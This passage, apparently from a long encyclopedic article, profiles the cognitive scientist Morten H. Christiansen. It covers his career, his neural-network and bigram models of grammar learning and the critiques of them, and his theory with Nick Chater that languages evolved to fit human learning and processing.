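# Morten H. Christiansen: from neural-network models of grammar to the debate over large language models

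## Who is Morten Christiansen, and how did he come to Cornell?

Morten H. Christiansen (born 1963) is a Danish cognitive scientist who studies how children learn language, how adults process it in real time, and how languages got their structure. He is the William R. Kenan, Jr. Professor of Psychology at Cornell University in Ithaca, New York, where he directs the Cognitive Science of Language Lab, and is also a professor at Aarhus University in Denmark. Since his doctorate in the early 1990s, he has argued that children learn grammar from the language around them, using general abilities to learn and remember, and need no inborn knowledge of grammar. He first made the case with small neural networks. Since 2022 he has also written about large language models (LLMs), neural networks that learn from text to predict the next word or word fragment and that underlie today's chatbots.

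Throughout his work, Christiansen has asked how much of language a learner can pick up from experience alone. When he was a student, linguists and psychologists disagreed sharply about the answer.

### The dispute he entered

Noam Chomsky, the American linguist whose ideas had dominated the field since the 1960s, argued that children could not learn grammar from experience alone. They hear a limited and untidy sample of sentences, and adults seldom tell them which sentences are wrong. English speakers accept "she gave the library a book" but find "she donated the library a book" odd, though hardly any parent has ever explained the difference. Yet almost every child masters the grammar of a first language within a few years. Chomsky proposed that humans are born with a universal grammar, meaning knowledge or principles specific to language, which the speech around a child then activates. In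 his doctoral thesis, *Infinite Languages, Finite Minds*, Christiansen (1994) described it as "a massive body of innately specified, language specific knowledge".

A newer, rival way of modelling the mind spread quickly in the second half of the 1980s. A connectionist model, an early form of today's neural networks, is a network of simple units that learns by adjusting the strengths of the connections between them. Researchers give it examples rather than rules of grammar. A learning procedure compares each output with the right answer, then changes every connection slightly to make the error smaller next time. If the task is to guess the next word of a sentence, the right answer is the word that comes next, so the network needs no teacher to mark its mistakes. Researchers use the same procedure for networks that have nothing to do with language. If such a general-purpose learner could master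 a fair part of grammar without a teacher's correction, the argument for an inborn grammar would be much weaker.

Such a network processes sentences through one form of statistical learning, which means picking up from experience the regularities of language, such as which words follow which. Anyone who has heard "the" thousands of times has good reason to expect a noun or an adjective next, and little reason to expect a verb. People disagreed about whether enough of these patterns add up to grammar, though few doubted that learners notice them.

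Both camps treated language as the decisive test. Steven Pinker and Alan Prince, who defended the view that the mind works by rules and symbols, wrote in 1988 that many observers expected connectionism to succeed or fail on its ability to account for human language. In 1993 Chomsky put the evidence for connectionist models of language at "about zero". Christiansen quoted both passages in the opening pages of his thesis and set out to answer them. He also objected that critics compared the measured results of working networks with the predictions of symbolic theories that often nobody had turned into a program, and that they tended to treat the failure of one network as a failure of all networks. He conceded that enthusiasts for networks risked the opposite mistake of ignoring everything the symbolic approach had taught the field.

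In his thesis, Christiansen accepted innate constraints on learning as long as they were not specific to language, but he rejected the idea that people are born with grammatical knowledge. He proposed that languages had evolved to fit the way people learn and process them.

### From Warwick to Ithaca

Christiansen entered cognitive science in 1989 as a master's student in the psychology department of the University of Warwick in England. In this field, psychologists, linguists, philosophers and computer scientists study the mind together. He then did his doctorate at the University of Edinburgh's Centre for Cognitive Science, and the Danish Research Academy paid for the first three years. In his acknowledgements, he named Nick Chater and Paul Schweizer as his supervisors and said he was especially grateful to Chater, with whom he had already written several papers.

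Chater taught Christiansen at Edinburgh and later became his co-author on almost all his theoretical work. Chater (2006), in *Curriculum Vitae*, gives 1965 as his year of birth, which makes him about two years younger than Christiansen. He had finished his Edinburgh doctorate in 1989 and lectured in psychology there from 1990 to 1994, while Christiansen was doing his research.

Much of that research took place in the United States. A Danish foundation, Knud Højgaards Fond, twice paid for study visits. In July and August 1992 Christiansen worked at Indiana University, where Douglas Hofstadter, the author of *Gödel, Escher, Bach*, gave him an office and a computer in his research centre. Hofstadter took him on again as a research assistant for four months in the spring of 1993. Christiansen then finished the thesis at Washington University in St. Louis, where he held a McDonnell Postdoctoral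 Fellowship before he had his doctorate. The fellowship was in a programme that combined philosophy, neuroscience and psychology. He also taught a graduate course at the university on connectionist modelling and computer processing of language.

In the summer of 1994, Christiansen briefly visited the University of California, San Diego, where Jeff Elman worked. Elman had devised the simple recurrent network, a small connectionist model that processes a sentence word by word, stores its previous state and learns to predict the next word. Elman commented on early versions of some thesis chapters, advised on the experiments and let Christiansen use his simulation program, Tlearn, for part of them.

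One copy of the thesis is dated October 1994, and the declaration in Edinburgh's repository copy is dated December 1994. He received the degree in 1995, according to the Royal Danish Academy of Sciences and Letters' profile *Morten H. Christiansen*. The thesis's subtitle, "Connectionism, Learning and Linguistic Structure", describes the research programme he has followed ever since.

By the end of the decade he was supervising students at Southern Illinois University. His entry in Neurotree, an online family tree of researchers and their students, lists Michelle Ellefson as his graduate student there from 1999 to 2002. He had probably left before she finished, because the entry also lists a research assistant working for him at Cornell from 2001. Chater's CV suggests the same year for the move. It lists a Human Frontier Science Program grant that began in October 2001, with Christiansen,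 of Cornell, as principal investigator of the whole network. The four-year project studied how children combine several kinds of clue when they learn a language. For example, the sounds inside a word and the words around it may both help a child tell nouns from verbs.

Christiansen rose from associate professor to full professor at Cornell. Michael Spivey, who taught alongside him in his early years there, described him to UC Merced (2024) as "a truly interdisciplinary cognitive scientist". Members of Christiansen's lab run behavioural and brain-imaging experiments, build computer simulations and analyse corpora (large collections of recorded or written language).

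Christiansen later took up the Kenan chair, an endowed professorship funded by income from a donation. Universities usually reserve such posts for distinguished senior scholars. *New book reintegrates the science of language*, a Cornell news release from April 2016 (Glaser, 2016), called him a professor of psychology, without the Kenan title. *The Royal Academy of Sciences and Letters welcomes new members*, the Royal Danish Academy's announcement of its new members for 2021, lists him with it. He most likely took up the chair between the two announcements, although the 2016 release may have left the title out.

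### Aarhus, Haskins and Santa Fe

Christiansen is based mainly at Cornell but has two other current affiliations. At Aarhus University he is professor in the cognitive science of language, in the School of Communication and Culture. The university's staff page, *Morten H. Christiansen*, also lists TrygFonden's Centre for Child Research, and a page of the same title from his literary agency, Felicity Bryan, adds the university's Interacting Minds Centre. His fields at Aarhus are the same as at Cornell: the acquisition, processing and evolution of language, and computational modelling. Two papers he co-wrote in 2023 compare how Danish and Norwegian speakers manage a conversation.

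He is also a Senior Scientist at Haskins Laboratories, a research institute in New Haven, Connecticut, that specialises in speech, language and reading. Haskins Laboratories' *Morten Christiansen, Ph.D* names him as an investigator on a project about why some people have more potential than others for learning language and literacy. This bears on his central question, because one would expect people to end up much alike if they learned language mainly by unfolding an inborn grammar, whereas learners who depend on experience should differ according to how much language they have met. Christiansen told Glaser that he found considerable differences in language processing even among well-spoken Cornell students, which he attributed to biological differences in how people handle sequences, combined with differences in experience.

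The Haskins page also lists Christiansen as co-director of Cornell's Cognitive Science Program and external professor at the Santa Fe Institute, a centre in New Mexico for the study of complex systems. Both titles look out of date. The newest publication on the page is from 2012. His publisher, Penguin, still lists the co-directorship on its author page, *Morten H. Christiansen*. But the linguist Daniel Midgley mentioned neither title when he introduced Christiansen in *The Language Game*, a 2022 episode of the podcast Because Language. He gave only the Kenan chair, the directorship of the lab, and the affiliations with Aarhus and Haskins. UC Merced also left out both titles in 2024.

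Jim Rutt, host of The Jim Rutt Show, got to know Christiansen when he spent a sabbatical at the Santa Fe Institute. Christiansen said on the show that his time there partly inspired him to treat language as a self-organising system, one whose order arises from interactions among its many parts rather than from an overall plan. For him, the parts are speakers in conversation. The idea gives him an answer to an obvious objection: if grammar is not in the genes, where does it come from?

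### The people he works with

In 1994 Christiansen wrote that he hoped for many more collaborations with Chater. The two edited a special issue of the journal *Cognitive Science* on connectionist models of language with the psychologist Mark Seidenberg in 1999, and a book on the subject in 2001. They later wrote *Creating Language* (2016), which Glaser described as the culmination of nearly two decades of work, and *The Language Game* (2022), for general readers.

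Chater is now Professor of Behavioural Science at Warwick Business School, and is at least as well known for his research on reasoning and decision-making as for his work on language. He co-founded a consultancy, Decision Technology, that applies such research for companies and governments. In 2023 he received the David E. Rumelhart Prize, named after one of the founders of modern connectionism, for work on the theoretical foundations of cognition. Christiansen and Mike Oaksford, Chater's longest-standing collaborator, edited a journal issue in his honour, and Christiansen told Warwick Business School that Chater's work joins psychology, philosophy, computational modelling, the language sciences and parts of economics.

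Christiansen has written about LLMs with two younger researchers, Pablo Contreras Kallens and Ross Kristensen-McLachlan. Contreras Kallens was a doctoral student in Christiansen's department at Cornell, and the researcher profile *Pablo Andrés Contreras Kallens* also lists a student position at UC Merced. In 2022 he and Christiansen published a study of how interdisciplinary cognitive science is, with Rick Dale, an earlier Cornell student of Christiansen's. Kristensen-McLachlan works at Aarhus in Denmark, where Christiansen has also worked. In 2023 Christiansen, Contreras Kallens and Kristensen-McLachlan wrote a letter to *Cognitive Science* on what LLMs reveal about statistical learning. On Bluesky, Christiansen (2025) described further work by the same three on reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people rank a model's answers and developers adjust the model towards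 the preferred ones.

### Honours

Christiansen has received honours from psychologists, cognitive scientists and humanities scholars, whose fields all study language. Penguin gives the dates of the honours up to 2017.

| Year | Honour | What it rewards or supports |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2006 | Charles A. Ryskamp Research Fellowship, American Council of Learned Societies | Research time for promising scholars who are not yet full professors |
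| 2009 | Fellow, Association for Psychological Science | Sustained contributions to psychological science |
| 2013 | Cognitive Psychology Section Award, British Psychological Society | Outstanding published research in cognitive psychology |
| 2013 | Fellow, Psychonomic Society | Standing as a researcher in experimental psychology |
| 2017 | Fellow, Cognitive Science Society | Sustained excellence in cognitive science |
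| 2021 | Member, Royal Danish Academy of Sciences and Letters | Scholarly distinction |
| 2022 | Foreign member, Royal Norwegian Society of Sciences and Letters | Scholarly distinction |
| 2024 | Distinguished Cognitive Scientist Award, UC Merced | Influential and groundbreaking work in cognitive science |

The Danish academy elected Christiansen, who made his name with computer simulations, to its class for the humanities and social sciences, whose members also include economists and a scholar of Nordic languages. The academy dates from 1742 and has about 250 members in Denmark and another 250 abroad, according to the University of Copenhagen's *Induction into the Royal Danish Academy of Sciences and Letters*.

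The award from the University of California, Merced, is the one most closely tied to his field. The university has given it since 2008, with money from Robert Glushko and Pamela Samuelson, and Christiansen was its fifteenth recipient. He accepted it in October 2024 with a public lecture, *The Language Game*. In the abstract, he wrote that "we have been thinking about language all wrong" (Christiansen, 2024). He attributed the patterns of language to generations of people using it, and denied that evolution had wired a universal grammar into the brain.

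## What did his early neural networks show about learning grammar?

Between 1994 and 2005, Christiansen and his co-authors built small computer models to find out how much grammar a learner can get from word order alone. Their neural networks learned to handle clauses nested inside other clauses, up to roughly the depth at which people also get confused. A simpler program, which only counted pairs of neighbouring words, chose the correct form of an English question that its training data did not contain. Critics later traced most of that program's success to a coincidence of English vocabulary.

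### How a simple recurrent network learns

Jeff Elman published the simple recurrent network in 1990, building on an earlier design by Michael Jordan. The network has one input unit for every word in its vocabulary. When the input is "boy", the unit for "boy" switches on and the others stay off. Activity then passes to a middle layer of "hidden" units. These also receive activity from context units, which hold a copy of the hidden layer's state from one word earlier. The hidden layer's new state therefore depends on both the current word and the words before it.

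Activity flows from the hidden layer to an output layer, which also has one unit per word. The more active an output unit is, the more strongly the network predicts that its word will come next. When the next word arrives, the learning procedure uses it to correct all the connections except those that copy the hidden layer to the context units, which stay fixed. The cycle then repeats with the new word.

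The network can learn which words are likely to come next, though it can rarely predict the exact word, since dozens of verbs could follow "the boys". Learning which words are likely takes some grammar. In "the boys who Mary loves run", the verb "run" has to agree with "boys", although the singular "Mary" is closer. To keep its errors low on such sentences, the network must retain the information that "boys" is plural until the verb. Elman (1991), in *Distributed Representations, Simple Recurrent Networks, and Grammatical Structure*, trained a network to predict the next word in sentences with several nested relative clauses.

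### Clauses inside clauses

Many linguists thought networks of this kind could not work in principle. In the 1950s Chomsky had proved that no machine with a fixed number of internal states can handle clauses nested to unlimited depth. A real neural network is such a machine, because its units have limited precision.

The difficulty comes from centre-embedding, a kind of nesting in which one clause interrupts another. A sentence with one interruption is easy enough to follow: "The girl that the cat bit saw the boy." Most readers get lost when there are two: "The girl that the cat that the dog chased bit saw the boy." They have to hold three nouns in mind before they reach a verb. The same events are easy to follow when each clause is complete before the next begins: "The dog chased the cat that bit the girl that saw the boy." English speakers can extend this right-branching pattern almost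 as far as they like, and a machine with a fixed number of states can handle it too.

In his thesis, Christiansen argued that a model of human language needs no more than the limited nesting that people manage. He tested whether networks could learn that much, using three artificial languages adapted from Chomsky's own proof. Their sentences consist of a string of "nouns" followed by equally many "verbs", each of which can be singular or plural:

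- In counting recursion, only the number of verbs has to be right. Chomsky compared this to nested "if … then" sentences.
- In mirror recursion, the last verb agrees with the first noun, the second-to-last verb with the second noun, and so on, as in English centre-embedding.
- In identity recursion, the first verb agrees with the first noun, the second with the second, so that the links cross. Dutch has such sentences. Word for word, one of them runs "the men have Hans Jeanine the horses help teach feed", meaning that the men helped Hans teach Jeanine to feed the horses.

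The networks learned all three patterns to a limited depth and, with an eight-word vocabulary, also handled new sentences. Their predictions got gradually worse with each extra level of nesting. Christiansen compared this decline with a 1986 experiment by Emmon Bach, Colin Brown and William Marslen-Wilson, in which German and Dutch speakers rated how easy such sentences were to understand. The speakers' ratings also fell with depth, and everyone found sentences with three levels hard.

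Christiansen then moved to sentences closer to English. Elman's artificial grammar had verb agreement, several types of verb and relative clauses. Christiansen added constructions such as "boy from town", "Mary's boy's cats" and "John says that Mary runs". He gave the network 150 hidden units and trained it on sets of 10,000 random sentences averaging about six words. To imitate a child's growing memory, he first reset the context units after every three or four words, then lengthened the span in stages. Networks with a full memory from the start did about as well overall but significantly worse on complex structures such as centre-embedding.

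He scored the predictions by how closely they matched the true probabilities of the next word, with 1 as a perfect match. Training raised the network's score from 0.33 to 0.79, but a table of how often each three-word string occurred in the training sentences scored 0.78. The gap was wider on a second grammar, with crossed links as in Dutch, where the network scored 0.81 and the table 0.76. Most of the sentences were simple, so these overall scores obscure how the network handled complex ones, but they suggest that much of its success came from short-range word statistics.

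### Why human-like failure counted as evidence

A conventional grammar program handles nesting by storing each noun that is waiting for its verb on a stack and removing the most recent one when a verb arrives. Given enough memory, it can process a sentence nested a hundred levels deep. To explain why people can't, linguists distinguish competence, a speaker's unlimited knowledge of grammar, from performance, what the speaker manages with limited memory. Christiansen objected that this distinction protects theories of grammar from awkward evidence, because a linguist can always blame performance. A neural network has no grammar stored separately from the connections that do the processing. Its limit on nesting comes from how it learns and works, without anyone having to add it.

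People can work out deeply nested sentences with practice, or with pencil and paper, and a defender of the separation can argue that they must therefore have the knowledge. Christiansen replied that they are then reasoning consciously, much as they would over a puzzle, with abilities that are not specific to language.

In *Toward a Connectionist Model of Recursion in Human Linguistic Performance* (1999), Christiansen and Chater developed the argument with simple artificial languages. Their model matched people in how hard centre-embedded sentences were relative to crossed ones, and in how much harder both were than right-branching sentences. These matches matter because failure on deeply recursive sentences is weak evidence by itself. A poor learner would fail on them too, and in the thesis even a table of word pairs reproduced the general decline in performance with depth.

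The crossed sentences are a better test because they formally require a more powerful grammar than centre-embedded ones. A theory that ranks sentences by the power of the grammar they require would predict that crossed sentences are harder, and in the thesis Christiansen had expected networks to find them so. But the networks did better on them than he expected, and Dutch speakers handle crossed sentences at least as well as German speakers handle centre-embedded ones.

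Another test comes from an error in judging grammar. "The girl that the cat that the dog chased saw the boy" is ungrammatical because the cat has no verb, yet English readers tend to find such sentences more acceptable than the complete versions. Christiansen and Chater traced the error to experience. A later network study, *Processing grammatical and ungrammatical center embeddings in English and German*, points out that German readers do not show the effect. German subordinate clauses put the verb last, so German readers have far more practice with verbs that pile up at the end of a sentence. The usual explanation is that memory overflows and the reader forgets that a verb is due, but that should affect German readers too.

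In 2001 Christiansen and Chater collected this research in *Connectionist Psycholinguistics*, an edited volume that also covers network models of speech, reading and language production.

### Learning a question from pairs of words

The earlier networks had learned from invented sentences. In 2005 Christiansen and Florencia Reali, both in Cornell's psychology department, turned to what adults actually say to small children. They chose the best-known example used to support Chomsky's "poverty of the stimulus" argument, which is based on children's limited experience of language.

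To turn "The man is hungry" into a question, an English speaker moves "is" to the front. "The man who is hungry is ordering dinner" contains "is" twice, and the speaker has to move the one in the main clause to ask "Is the man who is hungry ordering dinner?" A child who had learned to move the first "is" would say "Is the man who hungry is ordering dinner?" Defenders of universal grammar hold that children know the right version before hearing any examples of it, and must therefore be born knowing that grammar depends on clauses rather than word order.

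Reali and Christiansen, in *Uncovering the Richness of the Stimulus*, argued that other sentences supply indirect evidence. They built a bigram model, which estimates how likely each word is to follow the word before it, from 10,705 utterances by adults to children aged 13 to 21 months. None of these utterances was a question of this type. Voloshina, Serikov and Shavrina (2022), in *Is neural language acquisition similar to natural?*, note that an earlier study by John Lewis and Elman had trained a network on the same problem, but with artificially generated data.

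Many grammatical word pairs never appear in such a small collection, and a plain count would give them a probability of zero. The model therefore averages how often the second word follows the first with how common the second word is overall. It multiplies these averages for all the pairs to get a probability for the whole sentence, then picks the more probable version.

In the example, both versions contain "is the", "the man", "man who" and "ordering dinner", so only the other three pairs in each version affect the comparison. Suppose that all the words occur in the data, but that "who is" is the only one of these six pairs that does. Let *h* be half the overall frequency of "hungry" and *o* half that of "ordering". The other figures below come from a very similar collection of speech to children, in which "is" followed "who" about a quarter of the time and made up about 1.4% of all words.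 Each entry adds half the rate at which the second word follows the first to half the second word's overall frequency.

| Version | Pair 1 | Pair 2 | Pair 3 | Product |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| … who is hungry ordering … | who is: 0.128 + 0.007 | is hungry: 0 + *h* | hungry ordering: 0 + *o* | 0.135 × *h* × *o* |
| … who hungry is ordering … | who hungry: 0 + *h* | hungry is: 0 + 0.007 | is ordering: 0 + *o* | 0.007 × *h* × *o* |

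The unknown quantities cancel, and the correct question is about 19 times as probable as the incorrect one. Reali and Christiansen tested 100 pairs of this form, and the model assigned a higher probability to the correct version in 96. They concluded that the basic assumptions of the poverty-of-the-stimulus argument might need reappraisal.

### The objection: a lucky pair of words

The example also shows the weakness, because the correct choice depends entirely on "who is". Kam, Stoyneshka and colleagues (2008), in *Bigrams and the Richness of the Stimulus*, repeated the experiment with 9,643 utterances from the same recordings and got 87 of 100 pairs right. They traced 80 of the 87 to "who is" or "that is", one of which appears in every correct test sentence.

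Kam and colleagues then checked where these pairs occurred in the model's training data. All 12 cases of "who is" came from questions such as "Who is in there?", and all 23 cases of "that is" came from statements such as "That is a rose." None came from relative clauses. Because English uses the same words for different jobs, these pairs improved the model's results without it learning anything about relative clauses. When Kam and colleagues labelled the relative "who" and "that" as separate words, the success rate fell sharply. It was also low for related questions in which no such pair could help.

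| Test | Correct | Wrong | Undecided |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original type of question | 87% | 13% | 0% |
| Relative "who" and "that" labelled as separate words | 18% | 36% | 46% |
| "The" in place of relative "who" and "that" | 18% | 37% | 45% |
| "Is the wagon your sister is pushing red?" | 35% | 15% | 50% |
| "Does the boy who plays the drum want a cookie?" | 49% | 51% | 0% |
| Dutch questions that begin with the main verb | 32.5% | 55% | 12.5% |

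The model did slightly better on the wagon questions than the headline figure suggests, since it was right in 35 of the 50 cases where it made a choice. Still, a child who relied on word pairs would often make errors that children are not known to make. Kam and colleagues suggested that word-pair statistics might help a child get started before general rules take over, possibly with innate guidance.

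Reali and Christiansen's study already contained part of an answer. It also tested a model based on three-word strings and a simple recurrent network, which received the grammatical category of each word and could use context well beyond the previous one. The network preferred the correct questions too. But Kam and colleagues pointed out that Reali and Christiansen had tested these stronger models only on the original type of question, which the weakest model could already handle. In 2006, Amy Perfors, Joshua Tenenbaum and Terry Regier instead used a statistical program that evaluated whole grammars against a simplified sample of speech to children. They had written the candidate grammars themselves, so the program tested whether a child could choose the right kind of grammar from the evidence, but did not address where the candidates come from.

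The criticism seriously weakens the 96% figure as evidence that children could learn the rule from word pairs. It does not refute the broader idea that speech contains indirect evidence about sentences a child has never heard, because Kam and colleagues tested only the simplest way of using such evidence.

### From small networks to language models

The thesis networks had a vocabulary of a few dozen words and learned from sentences without meaning. The word-pair model learned from real speech, but it could only choose between two sentences the researchers had written and could not produce a question. Critics also doubted how well networks could generalise beyond their training. In 1994 Robert Hadley argued that they did so less powerfully than people, who can use a new word in positions where they have never heard it. Christiansen took the criticism seriously and reported some encouraging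 results in his thesis, but neither he nor others resolved the question with networks of this size.

Researchers now study the same questions with much larger networks. *Bigger is not always better* (Wilcox, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes two main uses for these networks, one of which is to explain why some words take longer to read than others. According to surprisal theory, the effort of reading a word grows in proportion to its surprisal, the negative logarithm of its probability in context. A word with a probability of one half has a surprisal of 1 bit, and a word with a probability of one eighth has a surprisal of 3 bits. Researchers use language models to estimate these probabilities, then compare the resulting surprisal values with people's reading times.

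The other use is to test poverty-of-the-stimulus arguments, as Reali and Christiansen did. A model's success counts against such an argument only if the model had no unfair advantage over a child, and most LLMs have had an enormous one. American children hear fewer than 100 million words before adolescence, whereas Meta's Llama 3 learned from as many as 15 trillion words and word fragments, over 150,000 times as many. Its training text may also have included linguistics articles that discuss the test sentences.

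Wilcox and colleagues therefore organised the BabyLM Challenge in 2023, in which teams trained models on 100 million words or fewer. The best models came within a few percentage points of people at judging whether sentences were grammatical, although their training methods were often very different from how children learn. All of them were trained only on English, so it is unclear whether they would do as well in other languages.

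## What theory of language did he build with Nick Chater?

Christiansen and Chater's central claim is that languages have evolved to fit the human brain. Speakers repeat the words and constructions that are easy to learn, say and understand, and over generations the difficult ones drop out. A child therefore learns a language that earlier learners have made learnable, and needs no inborn grammar to master it. The two set out this argument in a 2008 article and in 2016 added an account of how people process speech. Their theory belongs to the usage-based approach, which holds that grammar develops from language use through general abilities to learn and generalise.

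### Languages that adapt to their learners

Children learn the right grammar from limited evidence, so the way they learn must match the structure of what they learn. Chomsky explained this match by proposing that grammar is innate. In *Language as shaped by the brain* (2008), Christiansen and Chater argued instead that languages have adapted to the way people learn. A language that nobody can learn dies out, but people could survive without language, so languages are under more pressure to adapt than people are. Christiansen had already compared language in his thesis to a beneficial parasite, which cannot live without its host.

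In this evolution, constructions compete with one another. A construction is a word or word pattern together with its meaning. English past tenses show how the competition works. "Went" is irregular but so common that every child learns it. "Slept", "wept" and "kept" are less common, but a child who knows two of them can guess the third. An irregular form that is both rare and unlike any other is hard to learn, and speakers tend to stop using it.

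### The moving-target argument

The 2008 article also tried to show that a universal grammar could not have evolved, contrary to an influential 1990 proposal by Steven Pinker and Paul Bloom. Many rules of grammar look arbitrary. In "John sees him", for example, "him" cannot be John, though a different convention might have worked as well. Pinker and Bloom compared such rules to the settings of a modem, which can be almost anything as long as both machines use the same ones. They argued that children whose genes favoured the shared convention would learn it faster and later leave more offspring, until the convention became innate. Biologists call this shift from learned to innate the Baldwin effect.

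Christiansen and Chater replied with an argument that runs roughly as follows:

1. Natural selection can build a convention into the genes only if the convention stays the same for long enough.
2. Conventions change much faster than genes. Danish and Hindi grew apart from a common ancestor in less than 7,000 years, while archaic *Homo sapiens* took 100,000 to 200,000 years to become anatomically modern. A gene that helps children learn one word order becomes a handicap when the order changes.
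3. Human populations have lived apart for about 100,000 years, and their languages have diverged. If genes had tracked language, they would have diverged too, and babies would find their ancestors' language easier than others. In fact a baby of any ancestry can learn any language.
4. Arbitrary rules of grammar therefore did not enter the genes through adaptation to language.

Culture can change genes when it is stable. Genes for digesting milk, for example, spread once herding had made milk a permanent part of the diet. But it would be circular to explain the origin of universal grammar by supposing that the universal rules stayed fixed while everything else changed, because this assumes that a universal grammar was already keeping them fixed.

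Chomsky doubted that natural selection had produced universal grammar, so Christiansen and Chater also considered whether it could have arisen by accident. A grammar that fits on one page of text takes over 2,500 bits to specify, so the chance of producing it at random is less than 1 in 2²⁵⁰⁰. They put the number of people who have lived in the past two million years below 2³⁵. Common estimates are nearer 2³⁷, but either number is far too small to make such an accident likely. The calculation assumes a complex grammar that appears all at once. In 2002 Chomsky, Marc Hauser and Tecumseh Fitch had suggested that the part of the language faculty unique to humans and to language might consist only of recursion, the ability to put phrases inside phrases. Christiansen and Chater answered that so small an endowment would leave general learning to account for nearly all of language, which was their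 own position.

### Testing the argument on simulated populations

In *Restrictions on biological adaptation in language evolution* (2009), Chater, Reali and Christiansen examined the argument with computer simulations. The 2008 article describes an earlier version. A population of 100 agents speaks a language with 20 rules, each with two possible versions, and each agent has one gene per rule. A gene can favour either version or be neutral. The agents learn the language by trial and error, and their genes bias their guesses. The fitter half then reproduce, with some mutation, and their offspring learn the language.

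The table adds the results of two later studies by the same group.

| What the language does | What happens to the genes |
| --- | --- |
| Stays fixed | Genes that favour the actual rules soon take over |
| Changes for outside reasons, such as contact with other languages | Neutral genes take over |
| Changes ten times as fast as genes, partly under the genes' influence | Biased genes win only if that influence is very strong, above 50% |
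| Starts fixed, then changes faster and faster | Biased genes do well at first, then neutral ones increase |
| Changes, but keeps features that help communication | Those features can become innate |

According to a 2009 University College London news release, *Language driven by culture, not biology*, the researchers concluded that genes and language evolve together only when genes already determine the language almost entirely. Slow-changing genes can then shape a fast-changing language, but the reverse does not happen.

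The model is very simple, and its main result follows almost directly from the premise that language changes faster than genes. The less obvious findings are that even slow language change gives neutral genes some advantage, and that feedback from genes to language does not make Pinker and Bloom's proposal work unless the genes strongly influence language from the start.

The last two rows of the table show the limits of the argument. *The Biological Origin of Linguistic Diversity* (Baronchelli, Chater and colleagues, 2012) simulated the slow start because early language may have changed as slowly as early stone tools. *Biological Adaptations for Functional Features of Language* (Christiansen, Reali and Chater, 2011) found that useful features can become innate even while the language around them changes. The theory therefore allows that people evolved better memories or vocal tracts for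 language, and excludes only inborn rules that serve no purpose.

### What the critics said in 2008

*Behavioral and Brain Sciences* published the 2008 article with commentaries and a reply. The sharpest criticism came from Fitch, who accused Christiansen and Chater of setting up a false choice between biology and culture. Many songbirds learn their songs, and local dialects drift as the birds make copying errors. Yet biologists agree that each species has an inborn tendency to learn its own kind of song. Fitch thought this should be impossible if the moving-target argument were right. He argued that rapid change selects for abstract aids to learning, such as a better memory for sequences, which remain useful whatever the dialect.

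Christiansen and Chater accepted that people have an inborn readiness for language in this weak sense. But they argued that the constraints of a universal grammar are supposed to be arbitrary, and that before any gene supported them, nothing would have kept them stable long enough for selection to act. This answers Fitch's own example well, because memory for sequences is useful for much besides language. It works less well against the view that the inborn principles of grammar were useful from the beginning.

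Other critics questioned the relative speeds of linguistic and genetic change. Mark Pagel and Quentin Atkinson pointed out that some words in the Indo-European languages have changed surprisingly little over thousands of years. In their reply, Christiansen and Chater called faster linguistic change "a good first-order approximation" and granted that there might be exceptions. *An integrated model of gene-culture coevolution of language mediated by phenotypic plasticity* summarises objections by Szabolcs Számadó and colleagues, including that natural selection can work quickly in large, varied populations. The immune system, for instance, keeps up with most fast-changing germs. Christiansen and Chater had discussed that example in 2008, arguing that the body can add new antibodies without giving up old ones, whereas a bias towards one grammar makes the opposite grammar harder to learn.

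Adele Goldberg, a linguist who also rejects universal grammar, doubted that ease of learning decides which languages spread, since wars and migrations matter more. She added that if languages improve with age, young creole languages should be harder to learn than old ones, and there is no evidence that they are. Jean-Louis Dessalles argued that a language selected only for ease would shrink to nothing. Christiansen and Chater replied to both that a language must also let people say what they mean, so it always balances ease against expressive power.

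Experiments support that answer. Smith (2018), in *How Culture and Biology Interact to Shape Language and the Language Faculty*, reviews studies in which volunteers learned an invented language, and each person's attempt to recall it became the next person's lesson. When people only had to remember the language, it lost most of its words, until one label might cover squares of every colour. When pairs also had to communicate with it before passing it on, it developed reusable parts, such as one for shape and another for colour. This did not happen when pairs kept using the language without teaching it to anyone new. Smith still thinks biology and culture shaped language together, so these results support Christiansen and Chater's mechanism more than their view of the role of genes.

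### The Now-or-Never bottleneck

The 2008 article listed several pressures on language, from the structure of thought to the limits of memory. In "The Now-or-Never bottleneck" (2016), also in *Behavioral and Brain Sciences*, Christiansen and Chater concentrated on memory. People produce about 10 to 15 speech sounds a second, or roughly 150 words a minute. The auditory memory of a sound fades within about a tenth of a second, and new sounds interfere with it. Sounds other than speech blur into a buzz at more than about ten a second. People can hold only about four unrelated items in mind at once. A listener who waited for the end of a sentence before interpreting it would have forgotten the beginning.

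They call their solution Chunk-and-Pass processing. The listener immediately combines sounds into a chunk, a group that memory handles as one unit, and passes it up to a level that works with larger units and can hold them longer. Syllables become words, words become phrases, and phrases become an understanding of what the speaker means. A well-known memory experiment shows how much chunking helps. After long practice, one student could repeat 79 digits because he had learned to group them into running times. His memory for letters, which he could not group this way, stayed at about six.

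The sentence "Anna fed the cat" has 11 speech sounds and lasts about a second. By the time "fed" begins, the sound of "Anna" has faded, so the listener must already have stored it as a name. "Fed" joins it to make "Anna fed", and the listener now expects to hear whom or what Anna fed. "The" adds little by itself but signals that a noun is coming, and "cat" completes both the phrase and the event. The listener can now keep the meaning and forget the exact words. But if the speaker continues, "Anna fed the cat food to the dog", the listener has already made the cat the one who eats, and must rebuild the sentence without the original sounds. Christiansen and Chater regard the difficulty of such sentences as a sign that people have to get each chunk right the first time.

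The bottleneck would also explain the limits on nested clauses in their 1999 network model. Three nouns in a row cannot form a chunk when their verbs come later. Languages that put related words close together are easier to process, so speakers should favour such arrangements over time. On this theory, a child learning a language is learning to chunk quickly and accurately, much as a musician learns to read notes in groups.

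Klinton Bicknell, Florian Jaeger and Michael Tanenhaus objected that listeners do not discard sound so fast. If a word's first sound falls between the "d" of "dent" and the "t" of "tent", people can still use a later word such as "fender" or "campground" to decide which they heard. They must have kept some record of how the word sounded. Christiansen and Chater's account holds that only unprocessed sound disappears, and that a chunk can keep some detail. That fits the evidence, but it makes the theory harder to test, because a chunk that keeps enough detail would be hard to distinguish from a longer memory for sound. In their reply, Christiansen and Chater noted that most commentators accepted the bottleneck itself.

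David Medeiros, Massimo Piattelli-Palmarini and Thomas Bever argued that many universal features of language have nothing to do with processing. Christiansen and Chater had responded to this kind of objection in 2008, when they used work by Stephen Levinson to explain why "him" in "John sees him" cannot refer to John. A speaker who meant John could have said "himself", so a listener who hears "him" infers that the speaker means someone else. This explanation makes a favourite example of inborn grammar somewhat less arbitrary, but it does not show that every universal has a similar explanation.

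### Two books, and a game of charades

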